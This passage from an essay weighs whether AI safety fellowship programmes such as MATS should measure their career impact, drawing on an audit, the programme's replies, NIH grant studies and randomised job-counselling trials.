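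The answer can also depend on when the follow-up takes place. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, people who narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) received an average of $0.29 million less in NIH funding than the winners over the next five years. The funding gap disappeared in the following five years, and those who had missed out performed better than the winners. If AI safety fellowships mainly help people enter the field sooner, a large difference between participants and non-participants after one year could shrink to nothing after five.

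These studies followed scientists who mostly stayed in science. An experienced lawyer rejected by a fellowship can return to a well-paid career, so rejection might have a larger and more lasting effect on whether they enter AI safety.

### Should programmes spend time finding out?

In response to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS said the programme's main purpose is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. It therefore chooses the strongest applicants, even though many of them might eventually enter the field without the programme. He argued that applicants with a better option, such as a full-time job at an AI safety organisation, would presumably take it.

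Helping people enter the field sooner is a reasonable goal, especially if the dangers are close. The auditor pointed out that researchers could measure this by comparing how long admitted and rejected applicants took to find their first role. So far MATS has mainly reported how alumni think it affected their publications: 14% thought it had brought one forward by one to six months, and 10% by more than six. These figures don't measure how much sooner people started a job.

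Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, and he expected it had done the same for other large grantees. He thought its staff might judge impact better than an outside evaluator, because they understand the research and the strategic disagreements behind it. Critics answered that expertise in AI safety doesn't make someone an expert in evaluation, and that choosing the best available grant is different from measuring what a programme caused.

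The unpublished investigations may well be good, but applicants, smaller donors and other programmes can't learn from them. An engineer deciding whether to give up a salary for three months can't know what a funder concluded. Coefficient Giving could publish the method and the main result without revealing anything about individual fellows.

Kidd also objected that there was too little time, because he expected advanced AI within a few years and thought every round of MATS mattered. One commenter had suggested choosing fellows by lottery from among the best applicants, which would give much stronger evidence than a cutoff study. Kidd replied that MATS relies on senior researchers who supervise fellows without pay and choose whom they work with, and that some might leave if a lottery gave them weaker fellows. He added that the most important results would take another 6 to 18 months to appear.

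This is a good argument against a lottery at MATS, where supervisors are scarce, but it gives little reason not to look up past applicants. Looking them up would not change whom MATS admits, and people who applied in 2023 or 2024 have already had time to find jobs. If AI searched public profiles and a person checked the results, a few programmes could probably finish a first study within weeks. A lottery would also be easier for a large online course, where there is no risk of losing supervisors.

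Another commenter thought programmes should assume that they work and concentrate on improving. But a programme that measures only attendance or satisfaction may improve in ways that have no effect on careers. Some participants also give up pay, leave or time with their families, so a programme with no benefit may still do harm.

### What trials of retraining and job counselling found elsewhere

Even small charities can run randomised trials of career programmes. Alongside its trial of advising calls, Animal Advocacy Careers tested a nine-week online course that taught career strategy and helped people write a career plan. It registered its methods in advance and saw the results of both trials as tentative evidence of a benefit, despite some problems with the method.

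Governments have tested similar help for job seekers on a much larger scale. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined more than 200 studies of such programmes, some of them randomised. On average, the programmes had almost no effect in the short run, but the results improved two to three years after people finished. Programmes that built skills had larger average gains. The delay suggests that a follow-up after six or even eighteen months could underestimate the benefit of retraining.

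A French trial tested whether people who receive help finding work take jobs from those who don't. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied intensive job counselling for educated, unemployed young people. They randomly varied the share of job seekers offered counselling in each of 235 areas, from none to all, and then randomly chose who received the offer. After eight months, those offered counselling were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the gains did not last, and they came partly at the expense of other job seekers, especially where jobs were scarce.

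Displacement could also distort a cutoff study in AI safety. If an admitted fellow takes a job that a rejected applicant would otherwise have got, the admitted group gains one placement and the rejected group loses one. The programme would then appear to work even though it added no one to the field. The risk is greatest for junior research posts and should be much smaller for jobs that employers struggle to fill.

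Most people in the government studies were unemployed, and researchers usually judged success by employment or earnings. Experienced professionals entering AI safety typically leave a secure job and may accept lower pay. Nadia, the hypothetical security engineer, would count as a failure by those measures if she left the bank for a lower-paid AI safety job.
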